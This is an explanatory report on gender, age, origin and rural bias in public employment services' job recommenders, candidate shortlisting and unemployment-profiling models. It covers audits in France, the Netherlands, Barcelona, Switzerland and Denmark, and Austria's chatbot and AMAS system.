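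The more accurate models usually kept women and men more separate. The most accurate had an AUC of 0.94 for telling good matches from bad and a correlation of 0.72. The model with the lowest correlation, 0.57, had an AUC of 0.82. Another had an AUC of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.60, so a service might reduce segregation considerably for a modest loss of accuracy. But the data are simulated, and the test treats two sets of activities as a good match only if they come from the same occupation, which favours models that keep people in their current occupation. Suggestions based on past moves between occupations, like those in the Danish trial, could also preserve segregation, because women and men have tended to make different moves.

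Rural jobseekers and employers also fare worse. Schellingerhout and colleagues tested OKRA, their graph-based system, on Dutch recruitment data. Jobs outside the main urban area made up 65.8% of the vacancies but only about 60% of OKRA's recommendations. OKRA's nDCG ranking score was 0.769 overall, but 0.066 lower for rural candidates than for urban ones.

Methods other than graph networks also show this bias. A simple word-matching method ranked vacancies equally well for rural and urban candidates but cut the rural share of recommendations to about 56%. The least biased text model, conSultantBERT, was slightly more accurate for rural candidates and gave rural vacancies about 62% of recommendations, but its overall nDCG was only 0.393. The researchers do not report whether the smaller differences could be due to chance. In a public service, such bias would come on top of the shortage of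 rural adverts in the underlying data.

Audits of the jobs recommended to migrants and older people seem to be much rarer. The French, Dutch and Chinese pay gaps are all between women and men, so they do not show how large the gaps for other groups would be.

### Advice from chatbots

A chatbot can suggest a career using associations that its language model learned from text, without a database of vacancies or past hires. Austria's public employment service, AMS, launched one called Berufsinfomat in January 2024. The Local's *Austria launches new chatbot to help job seekers* (2024) reports that it combines ChatGPT with the service's own information on occupations, training and pay, and that it provides links to its sources.

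Users soon complained about stereotypes. The OECD's *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes complaints that the chatbot recommended science courses to men and humanities to women. In a debate, a member of the upper house of the Austrian Parliament said it would advise a young woman to study philosophy or design, a man to go into technology and a gay man to do something creative. These individual examples do not show how often the chatbot gave such advice, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

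Thomas Mader, who heads careers information and research at AMS, addressed the criticism in a June 2026 interview. The developers had designed the chatbot to answer mainly from the service's own sources but could not completely stop it from using the model's general knowledge. Mader said that this produced job suggestions based on stereotypes, and not only gender stereotypes. Staff now meet monthly to review content and analyse negative feedback without AI.

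Users can report only the bias they notice. A woman who receives a sensible list of office jobs cannot tell whether a man asking the same question would have seen engineering jobs. To detect such bias, staff would have to send the same question many times, changing only the sex, age or origin, and compare the answers. AMS does not seem to have published such a test. According to AMS, the chatbot gave 122,150 answers in 2025, compared with 42,605 counselling sessions at the service's careers centres, so even a small bias could affect many people.

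A newer experiment shows that later models can still be biased. THWS's *Artificial Intelligence Gives Women Lower Salary Advice* (2025), a release from a German university, reports that language models suggested lower salary targets to women than to men with identical profiles. The test covered advice on pay, not the choice of occupation. Still, if Elena entered the suggested figure as her minimum wage, matching rules would accept lower-paid vacancies for her.

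### Reducing the gaps

Deleting sex from the data is the simplest correction, but in France the 2.3% pay gap existed even though the data did not include sex. Replacing gendered words does not work much better. Rus and colleagues changed "she" and "he" to "they", and "woman" and "man" to "person", and retrained their text model. The AUC for predicting sex fell only from 0.94 to 0.93, and the pay gap rose to about €1,900 a year.

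Adversarial debiasing goes further by training two networks against each other. The first predicts matches. The second, the adversary, guesses the jobseeker's sex from the numbers that the first has calculated. Training then minimises

total loss = matching error − λ × adversary's error,

so the first network improves by matching well and by making sex harder to guess. A larger λ gives more importance to hiding sex. The table compares the corrections. Its French pay gaps are for people with comparable files who found work, so they start from 1.2% and not 2.3%.

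| Correction | Pay gap before | Pay gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing gendered words, Dutch CVs | €1,680 a year | €1,900 | 37% of industries found | 38% |
| Adversary, Dutch CVs | €1,680 a year | €180 | 37% of industries found | 21% |
| Adversary, France, λ = 0.001 | 1.2% | 0.1% | Recall@20 of 35.1% | 34.6% |
| Adversary, France, λ = 1 | 1.2% | 0.1% | Recall@20 of 35.1% | 33.5% |

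The Dutch accuracy figure is the share of people's industries of interest that a model could identify from the corrected CV data. It fell by almost half, which is a large loss. The averages also make the benefit look clearer than it is, because the median pay gap rose from €0.22 to €0.33 an hour. The effects varied by industry. In finance and accounting the gap fell from €3.64 to €1.42 an hour, but in education and research an advantage of €1.39 for women became a disadvantage of €1.41.

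The French correction reduced accuracy much less. With the weakest setting, recall@20 fell by half a point, while the gap in weekly hours shrank from 1.9 to 0.35 and the gap in male-dominated occupations from 24 points to 4.5. Stronger settings lowered recall more and barely reduced these gaps further. At λ = 1, recall fell by 1.8 points for women, whom the correction was meant to help, and by 1.3 points for men, though it was still higher for women.

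Recall may exaggerate the loss of accuracy, because it scores a model on predicting the jobs people took in an already unequal market. But the adversary removes any information associated with sex, including a woman's explicit wish for part-time work. Bied and colleagues leave a version that would keep stated criteria to future work. They report the gap in fit between women and men after the correction but not the average fit, so it is unclear whether everyone's lists followed their wishes less closely. No jobseekers have tried the corrected lists.

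Re-ranking changes the finished list without changing the model. Suppose Elena's top five vacancies have estimated hiring chances of 6%, 5%, 5%, 4% and 4%, and the service wants at least one from a male-dominated occupation. If the best of these is a dispatcher's job with a 3% chance, it replaces one of the 4% jobs, and the total falls from 24% to 23%. If her best chance in such an occupation were 0.5%, the total would fall to 20.5%. The service can see how much each person's total falls and limit the loss, which is harder with adversarial training.

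Forster and colleagues propose a more elaborate version. Separate programs would rank vacancies for the candidate, the employer and the regulator, and a voting rule would combine the three rankings. If a fairness measure then crossed a set threshold, the system would produce a new ranking. They have not built or tested the system, so nobody knows how much accuracy it would lose.

### Whether to follow stated preferences

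The best argument for following preferences is that jobseekers know things about their lives that the service does not. Someone who looks after a parent in the afternoon can't take a full-time job 40 kilometres away, however well it pays. Bied and colleagues cite research showing that women and men trade commuting time against pay differently. They also warn that people may discard a corrected list if it strays too far from what they want. Recommendations would then get worse without making the labour market more equal. The French field tests support this concern, since participants applied more often to vacancies that fitted their criteria.

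The opposing argument is that preferences partly reflect past exclusion. A woman may ask for short hours because she cannot afford childcare, or leave out technical jobs because employers have turned her down before. Different expectations alone can create a gap in applications. Suppose a woman and a man like a job equally and each has a 5% chance of getting it, but she thinks her chance is only 2%. Applying may seem worthwhile to him and not to her. She misses a job worth applying for, and a model trained on applications will predict that women are not interested.

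The French audit's adjusted pay gap of 0.4% controls for desired occupation and lowest acceptable wage, which treats both as free choices. If low expectations led some women to set a lower minimum, the adjustment counts the resulting pay gap as explained. The adjusted figure mainly measures the inequality the system adds to job seekers' requests, while the raw gap of 2.3% also includes inequality in those requests.

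A service can give some preferences more weight than others. Limits on hours and travel often reflect real constraints, and ignoring them wastes the jobseeker's time. Trials that suggested other occupations found that a jobseeker's choice of occupation is more open to change. The case for following a preference is weakest when the system has inferred it. If Elena asks for full-time work and the model ranks part-time jobs higher because other women with children took them, it replaces her stated preference with one inferred from their choices.

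A service could also test how firm jobseekers' stated preferences are. It could add two better-paid vacancies from outside the chosen occupation to the lists of a randomly chosen half of them, and record whether women and men apply. If many women did, their answers on the original form would have understated the range of jobs they were willing to do.

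## Unequal shortlists for employers

Employment services also draw up lists of jobseekers for employers. When a hotel asks for a receptionist, a member of staff searches the database and sends the hotel a few names. Jobseekers can see which vacancies the service recommends to them, but they never learn that a search left out their profile.

The most detailed evidence on this step comes from Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which finds candidates for local employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits about 497,000 of the agency's records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one jobseeker with one vacancy, so a person considered for 30 jobs appears 30 times.

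### From vacancy to employer

Barcelona Activa's analysts look for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The process has seven stages.

| Stage | Who decides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employer submits a vacancy | Employer | A documented check of its requirements |
| 2. Service assigns it to one analyst | Barcelona Activa | Any way to compare analysts' decisions |
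| 3. Analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords | Analyst | A record of the keywords |
| 4. Analyst searches the platform | Analyst and TalentClue | A record of the filters, and the platform's ranking method |
| 5. Platform returns matching profiles | TalentClue | A record of the profiles it left out |
| 6. Analyst reviews the profiles and writes a shortlist | Analyst | Reasons for choosing or rejecting anyone |
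| 7. Employer interviews and hires | Employer | Systematic data on the outcome |

A single analyst makes most of the decisions and keeps almost no record of them. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. Barcelona Activa's *Protocol for job offer management* bars vacancies that discriminate on either ground and warns employers of fines of up to €187,515. But if an analyst filtered by age, the service would have no record of it.

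Small gaps at several stages can compound into a large one. If women's chance of getting through is 10% lower than men's at each of three stages, their overall chance is about 27% lower (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73). Someone checking each stage separately might not think any of the gaps worth investigating.

### The disparate impact ratio

Galdón-Clavell measures these gaps with the disparate impact ratio:

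disparate impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the reference group.

For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000 a year, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women's records and 9.45% of men's. The rate for women was 0.786 times the rate for men.

A ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign, but it does not prove discrimination. Here women's rate was only 0.13 percentage points below the 7.56% needed to reach that threshold. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Analysts left women off the shortlist in 92.57% of records and men in 90.55%, a ratio of 1.02, which looks harmless. The ratio is best read together with the difference in percentage points.

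The 0.80 threshold comes from 1978 US guidelines, and neither EU nor Spanish law sets such a number. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to withdraw the guidelines, with a target date of January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has gone to the White House for review, and the US Justice Department considers the guidelines unconstitutional. The law that makes employers liable for unjustified disparate impact would stay in force, and auditors could still use 0.80 as a rule of thumb.

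### Near-equal hiring and unequal shortlists

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. These shares give a disparate impact ratio of (49.8 ÷ 51.5) ÷ (50.2 ÷ 48.5) = 0.93. The shortlists were much less equal, so an audit of overall hiring alone would have missed the problem.

| Records compared | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
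|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Jobs from €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Jobs over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Analysts shortlisted women as often as men for low-paid and part-time work, but less often for other work. However, many records probably have no salary, because analysts shortlisted men in 11.89% of all records but in less than 9.5% of the records in every salary band. Shortlisting must have been more common in the records without a salary.

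The gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates is largest among candidates aged 46 to 55, but it doesn't grow steadily with age. The ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.94 for candidates aged 16 to 25, 0.87 for those aged 26 to 35 and 0.93 for those aged 36 to 45. Because candidates aged 46 to 55 also had the highest shortlisting rate overall, women in this group were not necessarily shortlisted less often than younger women.

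The service also matched women to worse-paid vacancies. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for women's vacancies and €17,639 for men's, a gap of 6.5%. Women's vacancies paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. The gap was widest in internet and technology, at €2,012. Matching women and men to different sectors therefore cannot explain the whole gap, but matching them to different jobs in the same sector might, since a technology firm hires both office assistants and programmers. The records contain nothing about candidates' skills, qualifications or experience beyond their level of education.

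In several sectors, the shortlists were more segregated by gender than the pools of matched candidates. Women were 27.0% of matched candidates in real estate and architecture but 14.6% of those shortlisted, so their shortlisting rate was less than half of men's. Their share also fell in metalworking, energy and logistics. In healthcare, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. This implies that men's shortlisting rate in healthcare was 0.78 times women's, so by the same standard men were at a disadvantage there. The other 15 sectors showed no significant change.

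Education may explain part of the gap between women and men. Analysts shortlisted most groups with higher education 40% to 42% less often than high-school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were entry-level. Women made up 58% to 62% of several of the more educated groups, but only 37% of people with a secondary certificate. A preference for less educated candidates would therefore lower women's shortlisting rate even if analysts ignored sex.

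### Small groups and missing records

People over 55 make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the records contain practically none of them at any stage. Galdón-Clavell gives three possible explanations: the service did not reach them, analysts or employers excluded them, or someone removed them when preparing the data. The third seems the most likely, because it would be strange if so few had registered in five years. Barcelona Activa could check this by counting the people over 55 in its original database.

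Analysts shortlisted Spanish candidates in 10.27% of records, candidates from other EU countries in 5.80% and those from outside the EU in 6.48%. The ratios to the Spanish rate are 0.565 and 0.631, lower than any of the gender ratios in the table. But 14.5% of records are missing a country of origin, and the audit could not account for language skills or whether employers recognise a foreign diploma.

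The figures for candidates from outside the EU also contain an error. Galdón-Clavell reports 242 such candidates and says the service forwarded 0.077% of them to employers. One person out of 242 would be 0.41%, so either the group was larger or the rate is wrong. If the rate is right, the service may have forwarded only one or two people.

Non-binary candidates had the lowest ratio, 0.295. The service shortlisted them in 3.51% of records, or 10 out of 285, compared with about 34 at the rate for men. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, although a few people with many records each could account for much of it. The service forwarded none of them to an employer, but this is weaker evidence because, at the rate for Spanish candidates (0.518%), it would have forwarded only one or two out of 285, with about a 23% chance of forwarding none.

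Other figures are also inconsistent. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24% of records lack gender, which would leave about 378,000, but also reports over 240,000 records each for women and men, or over 480,000 in total. The published discard rates are 35.4% for men and 36.9% for women, but no age group has a rate above about 13%, so the rates by gender and by age must use different definitions or different records.

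The hiring figures are the least reliable. Barcelona Activa did not systematically collect outcomes, so the figures include only the hires it happened to learn about. Its current protocol, which dates from 2024 or later, requires employers to report the result or risk a three-month suspension. If they comply, a future audit could reliably compare shortlists with hires.

Repeated records are also a problem for the usual significance tests, which treat 30 records of the same person as 30 independent pieces of evidence. The gaps for mid-salary and full-time jobs are probably too large to be due to chance, but they are less certain than the published p-values suggest.

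### The platform, the analyst or the applicants

Suppose a search for a hotel manager returns 50 women and 70 men, and the analyst shortlists one in ten of each. If 100 women and 100 men in the database could do the job, the search put women at a disadvantage, but if only those 50 women and 70 men could do it, the search made no errors. Barcelona Activa can't tell which happened because it keeps no record of the profiles the search left out.

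The sector comparisons narrow down the possible explanations a little, since they start from candidates the search had already found. A fall in women's share between matching and shortlisting suggests that the analyst's choices played a part. But TalentClue also ranks the results, and an analyst who reads only the first page sees only the highest-ranked candidates. The men may also have had more relevant experience, which the records do not show.

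Candidates' own wishes could also contribute to the gap in full-time jobs. Under the current protocol, the service advertises vacancies and forwards only candidates who are interested and available. If analysts worked this way during the audited years, a woman who turned down a full-time job would have lowered women's shortlisting rate. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' wishes cannot explain the gap, because analysts choose which vacancies to match people with, but this seems too strong.

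If the platform causes the unequal shortlists, the service needs different software or settings. If the analysts cause them, it needs written criteria and a second reader. Neither remedy would help much if women with the right experience rarely register.

The supplier's secrecy makes it harder to choose between these remedies. TalentClue has not told Barcelona Activa or the auditors how it matches profiles, how much weight it gives each criterion or whether it has tested for bias. France Travail also uses commercial matching software, but sets the weights itself. In Barcelona, the analysts do not know whether the platform looks for exact words or similar meanings. If it looks for exact words, a search for *ingeniero* (engineer) would miss a woman whose profile says *ingeniera*, and an analyst who knew this could search for both.

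A service could investigate some of this without seeing the supplier's code. It could add paired test profiles to the database, like those in the experiment on Chinese job boards, and record where ordinary searches rank them. It would also need to log analysts' keywords and filters, which requires nothing from the supplier except perhaps an export function. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies make access to documentation, test results and operating data a condition of the contract. This would be easiest to negotiate before signing, while the supplier is still trying to win the contract.

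### Changes from 2017 to 2022

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%, possibly because more people were competing for each vacancy. Halving both rates would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points without making the process any fairer, but the gap shrank by more than that. If the numbers of women and men were roughly equal, the disparate impact ratio rose from about 0.69 to 0.87.

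The figures improved, but the cause is unknown. The mix of vacancies may have changed, and the 2017 data cover only four months. The ratios for the whole period do not show this change, so the 0.786 ratio for mid-salary jobs may not describe either the first year or the last.

Galdón-Clavell concludes that services should monitor such figures continuously as well as commissioning occasional audits, and that outside evaluators could help. Galdón-Clavell's own organisation, Eticas, does this kind of work, and CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists it as a specialist in auditing digital services in its entry for the project that funded the audit. The recommendation is still reasonable, because a single audit in 2017 would have given a very different picture from one in 2022. But a service may not need to hire a company, since Barcelona Activa could produce a yearly table of shortlisting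 rates by sex, age and origin from the records it already has.

### Comparisons with Switzerland and Denmark

Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Monitoring hiring discrimination through online recruitment platforms*, studied recruiters who searched for candidates on the website of the Swiss public employment service. They had a record of what recruiters saw and did, which the Barcelona audit lacked. The data cover more than 450,000 searches between March and December 2017, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites*. Recruiters were shown 16.9 million profiles and opened 3.4 million of them.

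Hangartner and colleagues used machine learning to compare jobseekers who differed in ethnicity or gender but were alike in every other relevant detail that recruiters could see. Recruiters contacted people from immigrant and minority ethnic groups 4% to 19% less often than similar people from the majority, depending on their country of origin. They also contacted women 7% less often than men in occupations dominated by men, and men less often than women in occupations dominated by women. Recruiters did not seem to spend less time on the profiles of people from ethnic minorities.

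As disparate impact ratios, the penalties for origin range from 0.81 to 0.96, and the penalty for women is 0.93. All of them would pass the 0.80 test, so a service that investigated only lower ratios would miss this discrimination. Yet they are much better evidence of discrimination than Barcelona's lower ratios, which do not account for differences in qualifications or experience. The Swiss study does not show whether the site's search function treated people equally, because it starts from the profiles that recruiters saw.

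A Danish audit compares the software with the recruiters who use it. Jobindex, a private company that runs Denmark's largest job portal, has a program that suggests candidates to its recruiters before they search the database themselves. According to *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025), the program uses a language model that reads a CV and a job advert together and predicts how well they match. The database held more than 160,000 CVs.

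*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that the program listed 100 candidates for each job, whether or not a recruiter looked at them, and that women were consistently under-represented. On a fairness score where higher is fairer, the full lists averaged 0.64 and the top of the lists 0.70. The candidates whom recruiters contacted scored about 0.81, so sending the program's lists straight to employers would probably have made the outcome less equal. One possible cause is that the program was trained on data from years when recruiters still saw candidates' names and photographs in the search results.

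The program's bias may have come from recruiters' past choices, so the Danish result does not mean that recruiters are generally fairer than software. The result also does not cover every kind of unfairness that jobseekers report. Kaya and Bogers surveyed 246 jobseekers, and 74 said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work. These 74 most often suspected age as the cause.

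## Predicting who will stay unemployed

Employment services use profiling models at registration to predict which jobseekers will still be out of work a year later, but these models make many mistakes. How much harm a mistake does depends on where the service sets its cut-off and on what each category of jobseeker receives.

### From past records to a category

Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, built profiling models for Germany, whose employment service relies mainly on caseworkers' judgement. Their data came from a 2% sample of the country's labour market records and covered 643,690 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2016. For each spell they collected 157 facts known on the day it began, such as age, last wage, total time in work and time since the last job. The models predicted whether a spell would last more than a year, as about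 15% did.

The researchers trained the models on spells from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on spells from 2016. Testing on a later year is right because a service will use its model on people who register after the training data end. It also takes a year to find out who became long-term unemployed, so a model always reflects the labour market of at least a year earlier.

The most common method, logistic regression, gives each fact a weight and adds up the weights that apply to a person. It then turns the total into a chance between 0 and 1:

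chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)).

Other methods combine many decision trees and can weight the same fact differently for different people. For example, a long gap since the last job could raise the predicted risk more at 55 than at 25.

The service then chooses a cut-off that turns each jobseeker's predicted risk into a category. It can fix a level of risk, as in Flanders, or flag as many people as its budget allows, such as the riskiest 10% of new jobseekers. With a stricter cut-off, a larger share of the flags are right, but the model misses more people who need help.

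### How often the predictions are right

Suppose 1,000 people register and 200 of them will become long-term unemployed. A model correctly flags 140 of those 200 (70%) as at risk and wrongly flags 200 of the other 800 (25%).

| | Will become long-term unemployed | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 200 | 340 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 600 | 660 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 140 + 600 = 740 people, or 74%. Predicting that no one will become long-term unemployed would be right 80% of the time but would identify no one who needs help. Only 140 of the 340 people the model flags (41%) are at risk, but that is still better than the 20% expected from picking people at random. The other 200 are false positives, who may take up counselling time they don't need. The 60 false negatives may wait months for help.

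The German results follow the same pattern. The best model, which used a decision-tree method called gradient boosting, correctly classified 84.7% of the 2016 unemployment spells when it flagged the riskiest 10%. Only 12.8% of the spells became long-term, so labelling none as long-term would have been correct for 87.2%. But the spells the model flagged were almost three times as likely to become long-term as spells picked at random.

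| Model and cut-off | Flags that were right | Long-term spells found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression, riskiest 10% | 32.8% | 25.6% |
| Gradient boosting, riskiest 10% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| Plain logistic regression, riskiest 25% | 24.6% | 47.9% |
| Gradient boosting, riskiest 25% | 29.6% | 57.6% |

In these data, a service that could help only 10% of jobseekers would find about four more of every 100 long-term unemployment cases by switching to the better model. If it kept the simple model and helped 25% of jobseekers, it would find 22 more, but it would have to help two and a half times as many people, so the better model may still be the cheaper improvement.

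Two newer studies use German records to examine such choices. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses 553,980 spells to study how well prediction can identify the people with the longest expected unemployment. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) examines choices in designing a profiling system, including whether to give the model more data. It estimates how much extra data would benefit jobseekers but not what the data would cost.

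Kern and colleagues cite a review of models in several countries that found accuracy of 60% to 86% and AUC scores of 0.63 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their own best model had an AUC of 0.77. Readers cannot use the accuracy figures to rank the countries, because each service predicts a different outcome and long-term unemployment is more common in some places than others.

Kern and colleagues report that the Swedish service's model is a logistic regression, but they give no accuracy figure for it. They cite Swedish and Swiss research that found statistical models much better than people at predicting long-term unemployment. *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)* (2023), a policy brief from the EU-funded HECAT project, mentions a Swedish system for checking whether people on benefits had met their obligations. That system got 10% to 15% of its decisions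 wrong, but this error rate does not describe the profiling model.

A score can also be useful for ranking people without being a probability. According to the HECAT brief, the developers of Ireland's profiling model reviewed it in 2014 and concluded that its score was unlikely to predict the probability of long-term unemployment. The score instead measured how disadvantaged people were relative to one another. A counsellor could use such a score to decide whom to call first, but should not use it to tell someone that they have a 60% risk of long-term unemployment.

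A service might also ask people what they expect. In their 2026 work on guidance, Crépon and colleagues found that French jobseekers' expectations helped predict who found work. A machine-learning method used only these expectations to sort people into pessimistic, rational, optimistic and over-optimistic groups. Asking people costs little and could show what kind of advice a person needs, which a risk score does not. But people might answer differently if they knew their answer affected their support.

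### Equal errors and unequal flags

Suppose the model from the worked example is used on two groups of 1,000 people each. In one group, 40% will become long-term unemployed, and in the other, 15%. Its error rates are the same in both groups.

| | Group with 40% risk | Group with 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Will become long-term unemployed | 400 | 150 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of these) | 280 | 105 |
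| Wrongly flagged (25% of the others) | 150 | 213 |
| All flagged | 430 | 318 |
| Flags that are right | 65% | 33% |

People with the same outcome are equally likely to be flagged in either group, so the model treats the groups equally by that standard. It treats them unequally by another standard, because its flags are correct twice as often in the first group. It also flags 43% of one group and 32% of the other.

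Correcting one difference between the groups makes another worse. To get 65% of its flags in the second group right and still find 105 people at risk, the service would have to cut the wrong flags there from 213 to 56. Only 6.6% of the people in that group who were not at risk would then be flagged, compared with 25% in the first group. Körtner and Bonoli point out that many fairness standards cannot all be met at once unless the groups have equal risks or the predictions are perfect. A service therefore has to decide which difference matters most.

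In *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, Desiere and Struyven (2020) found that a Flemish prototype was more accurate than simple rules but also more likely to discriminate against jobseekers of foreign origin. At the most accurate cut-off, among people who went on to find a job, those of foreign origin were 2.6 times more likely than others to have been flagged as high-risk. The model did not use origin as an input, but Kern and colleagues note that origin is closely related to inputs it did use, such as language skills. A higher cut-off reduced the gap.

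A ratio of 2.6 does not prove that the model exaggerated the risk for people of foreign origin. In the example above, flags that are equally reliable for both groups produce a ratio of 3.8 (25 ÷ 6.6). But the Flemish figure covers people who did find work, and those of foreign origin were flagged unnecessarily more often than others.

Maynooth University's *Digitalisation in Public Employment and Guidance Services*, a set of slides on the Flemish study, adds that the harm depends on whether the service supports flagged people or monitors them. An unnecessary course offer wastes an afternoon or two, while unnecessary checks on someone's job search could cost them part of their benefit.

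In the German models, the choice of cut-off can even change which group is favoured. Kern and colleagues compared three rules for choosing whom to support, one inspired by Austria's plan to concentrate on people with medium prospects. The table shows the differences for the best model, in percentage points.

| Whom the service supports | Women compared with men | Non-Germans compared with Germans |
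|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | +3 | −6 |
| Riskiest 25% | +7 | −12 |
| Middle 50% | −3 | +23 |
| Actual share of long-term spells | +1 | −2 |

The models did not use sex or nationality as inputs. Under the first two rules, non-Germans were less likely than Germans to qualify for support, and the gap was larger than their slightly lower rate of long-term unemployment would justify. Under the third rule, they were far more likely to qualify. The records may understate non-Germans' risk of long-term unemployment. A recorded spell of unemployment can end because someone stops contacting the service, so people who gave up or left the country would look like people who had found work.

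Kern and colleagues do not think a service must remove every such difference. Under German law, employment support should improve women's position in the labour market, so a service could accept a model that flags women more often if the people it flags get extra help.

### Austria's three groups

The best-documented profiling system is Austria's AMAS (*Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem*, or labour market chances assistance system). AMS announced it in 2018 and tested it, but a dispute with the data protection authority blocked its national introduction. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), the developers' method paper, defines short-term success as at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and long-term success as at least 180 days within two years.

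AMAS uses the two chances to sort people into three groups, and AMS planned different support for each.

| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High chances | Short-term chance above 66% | Mostly self-help, since AMS expected them to find work anyway |
| Middle | Everyone else | Most of the expensive training and job subsidies |
| Low chances | Long-term chance below 25% | Cheaper counselling from outside organisations |

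In a note on how to explain the system to clients, AMS wrote that all three groups would still get help finding vacancies and that the score was a second opinion for the counsellor.

The method paper prints the equation for the short-term chance of people with complete records at the start of their unemployment. These are some of its weights:

| Characteristic | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.10 |
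| Woman | −0.14 |
| Woman with care duties | a further −0.15 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Apprenticeship or vocational school | +0.28 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Region with a weaker labour market | −0.18 to −0.83 |
| In work for less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |
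| Unemployed in at least three of the past four years | +1.98 |
| A past spell of 180 days or more | −0.80 |
| Past participation in a support programme | −0.21 to −0.57 |

The starting value applies to a young Austrian man with only compulsory schooling and steady past work in services, who lives in the strongest type of region. His chance of finding work is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.10)) = 52%. With an apprenticeship, it would be 59%.

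Suppose Elena is an Austrian citizen with an apprenticeship, has no care duties and lives in the same type of region. Her total is 0.10 − 0.14 − 0.13 + 0.28 = 0.11, which gives a chance of 53%, compared with 56% for a man with the same record. Three years later, her chance would drop to 39% on the day she turns 50, because the equation has only three age groups. She would probably be in the middle group at both ages.

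Work history affects the result most, as AMS also told Austria's equal-treatment ombud in answers that the digital-rights group epicenter.works published. People who were unemployed in at least three of the past four years get a large positive weight, probably because many of them are seasonal workers who return to work every year. The negative weights for having taken part in past programmes are harder to justify. Counsellors tend to offer programmes to people who are struggling, so taking part is a sign of difficulty even if the programme helped. Someone who accepts a course now could get a lower score the next time they are unemployed.

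Holl and colleagues measured accuracy only for the high and low groups, leaving out the middle group, which contains the hardest cases. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) report in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* that the published hit rates range from 80% to 91%. AMAS consists of 96 models, one for each combination of four types of work record, two definitions of success and 12 points during a spell of unemployment. AMS published hit rates for only a few of these models, and none for migrants with incomplete records at the start of a spell.

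### Whether AMAS disadvantages women

Allhutter and colleagues criticised the model for giving women a negative weight and for lowering only women's scores for care duties. The head of AMS replied that care duties had hardly any effect on men's chances in the data, and AMS argued that the model only showed the "harsh reality" of the labour market. The researchers objected that the model could make that reality worse. If it puts more women in the low group and they get less support, fewer of them will find work, and the next version of the model will predict a lower chance of work for women.

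The effect of a negative weight depends on which cut-off a person is near. For example, a man with a total of 0.70 would have a 67% chance, which puts him in the high group with little support. A woman with the same record but a total of 0.56 would have a 64% chance, which puts her in the middle group, where she can get training. Near the lower cut-off, a similar penalty could move a woman out of the middle group, and she would lose access to that training. The printed equation covers only the short-term chance, so it does not show how many women this would affect.

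Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, were the first to test AMAS on real jobseekers. They rebuilt its model for young adults from published weights and applied it to people under 25 who registered in Vienna in 2014. Their data covered 678 people, and they kept 30% (about 200) for testing. AMAS places people this young in only the high and middle groups.

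The model put 33% of the sample in the wrong group. Predicting that nobody would find enough work would have been wrong about as often, since about a third of the sample did. Only half of the people in the high group found enough work, compared with 73% in AMS's own documentation. The model also put 85% of those who found enough work in the middle group, where they would have qualified for support they did not need.

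Women who needed help were more likely than men to miss out. Among people who did not find enough work, the model wrongly placed women in the high group more often than men, by 19 percentage points. This is partly because the young adults' model gives women a positive weight of 0.20, whereas the main model gives them a negative weight, although the young adults' model subtracts 1.05 for women with children. Women in the sample found work more often than men, by about nine percentage points, but the model's predictions doubled this difference.

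The 2020 criticism and the 2025 test concern opposite errors. The main model lowers women's scores, which could push some of them into the low group. The young adults' model raises the scores of women without children and puts too many of them in the high group. Both errors would reduce women's access to the programmes that AMS planned to offer mainly to the middle group.

The 2025 result is limited evidence of actual harm. The published figures imply that the model put only about 17 women and two men in the high group, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Allhutter and colleagues also report that under-25s would have kept full support whichever group they were in.

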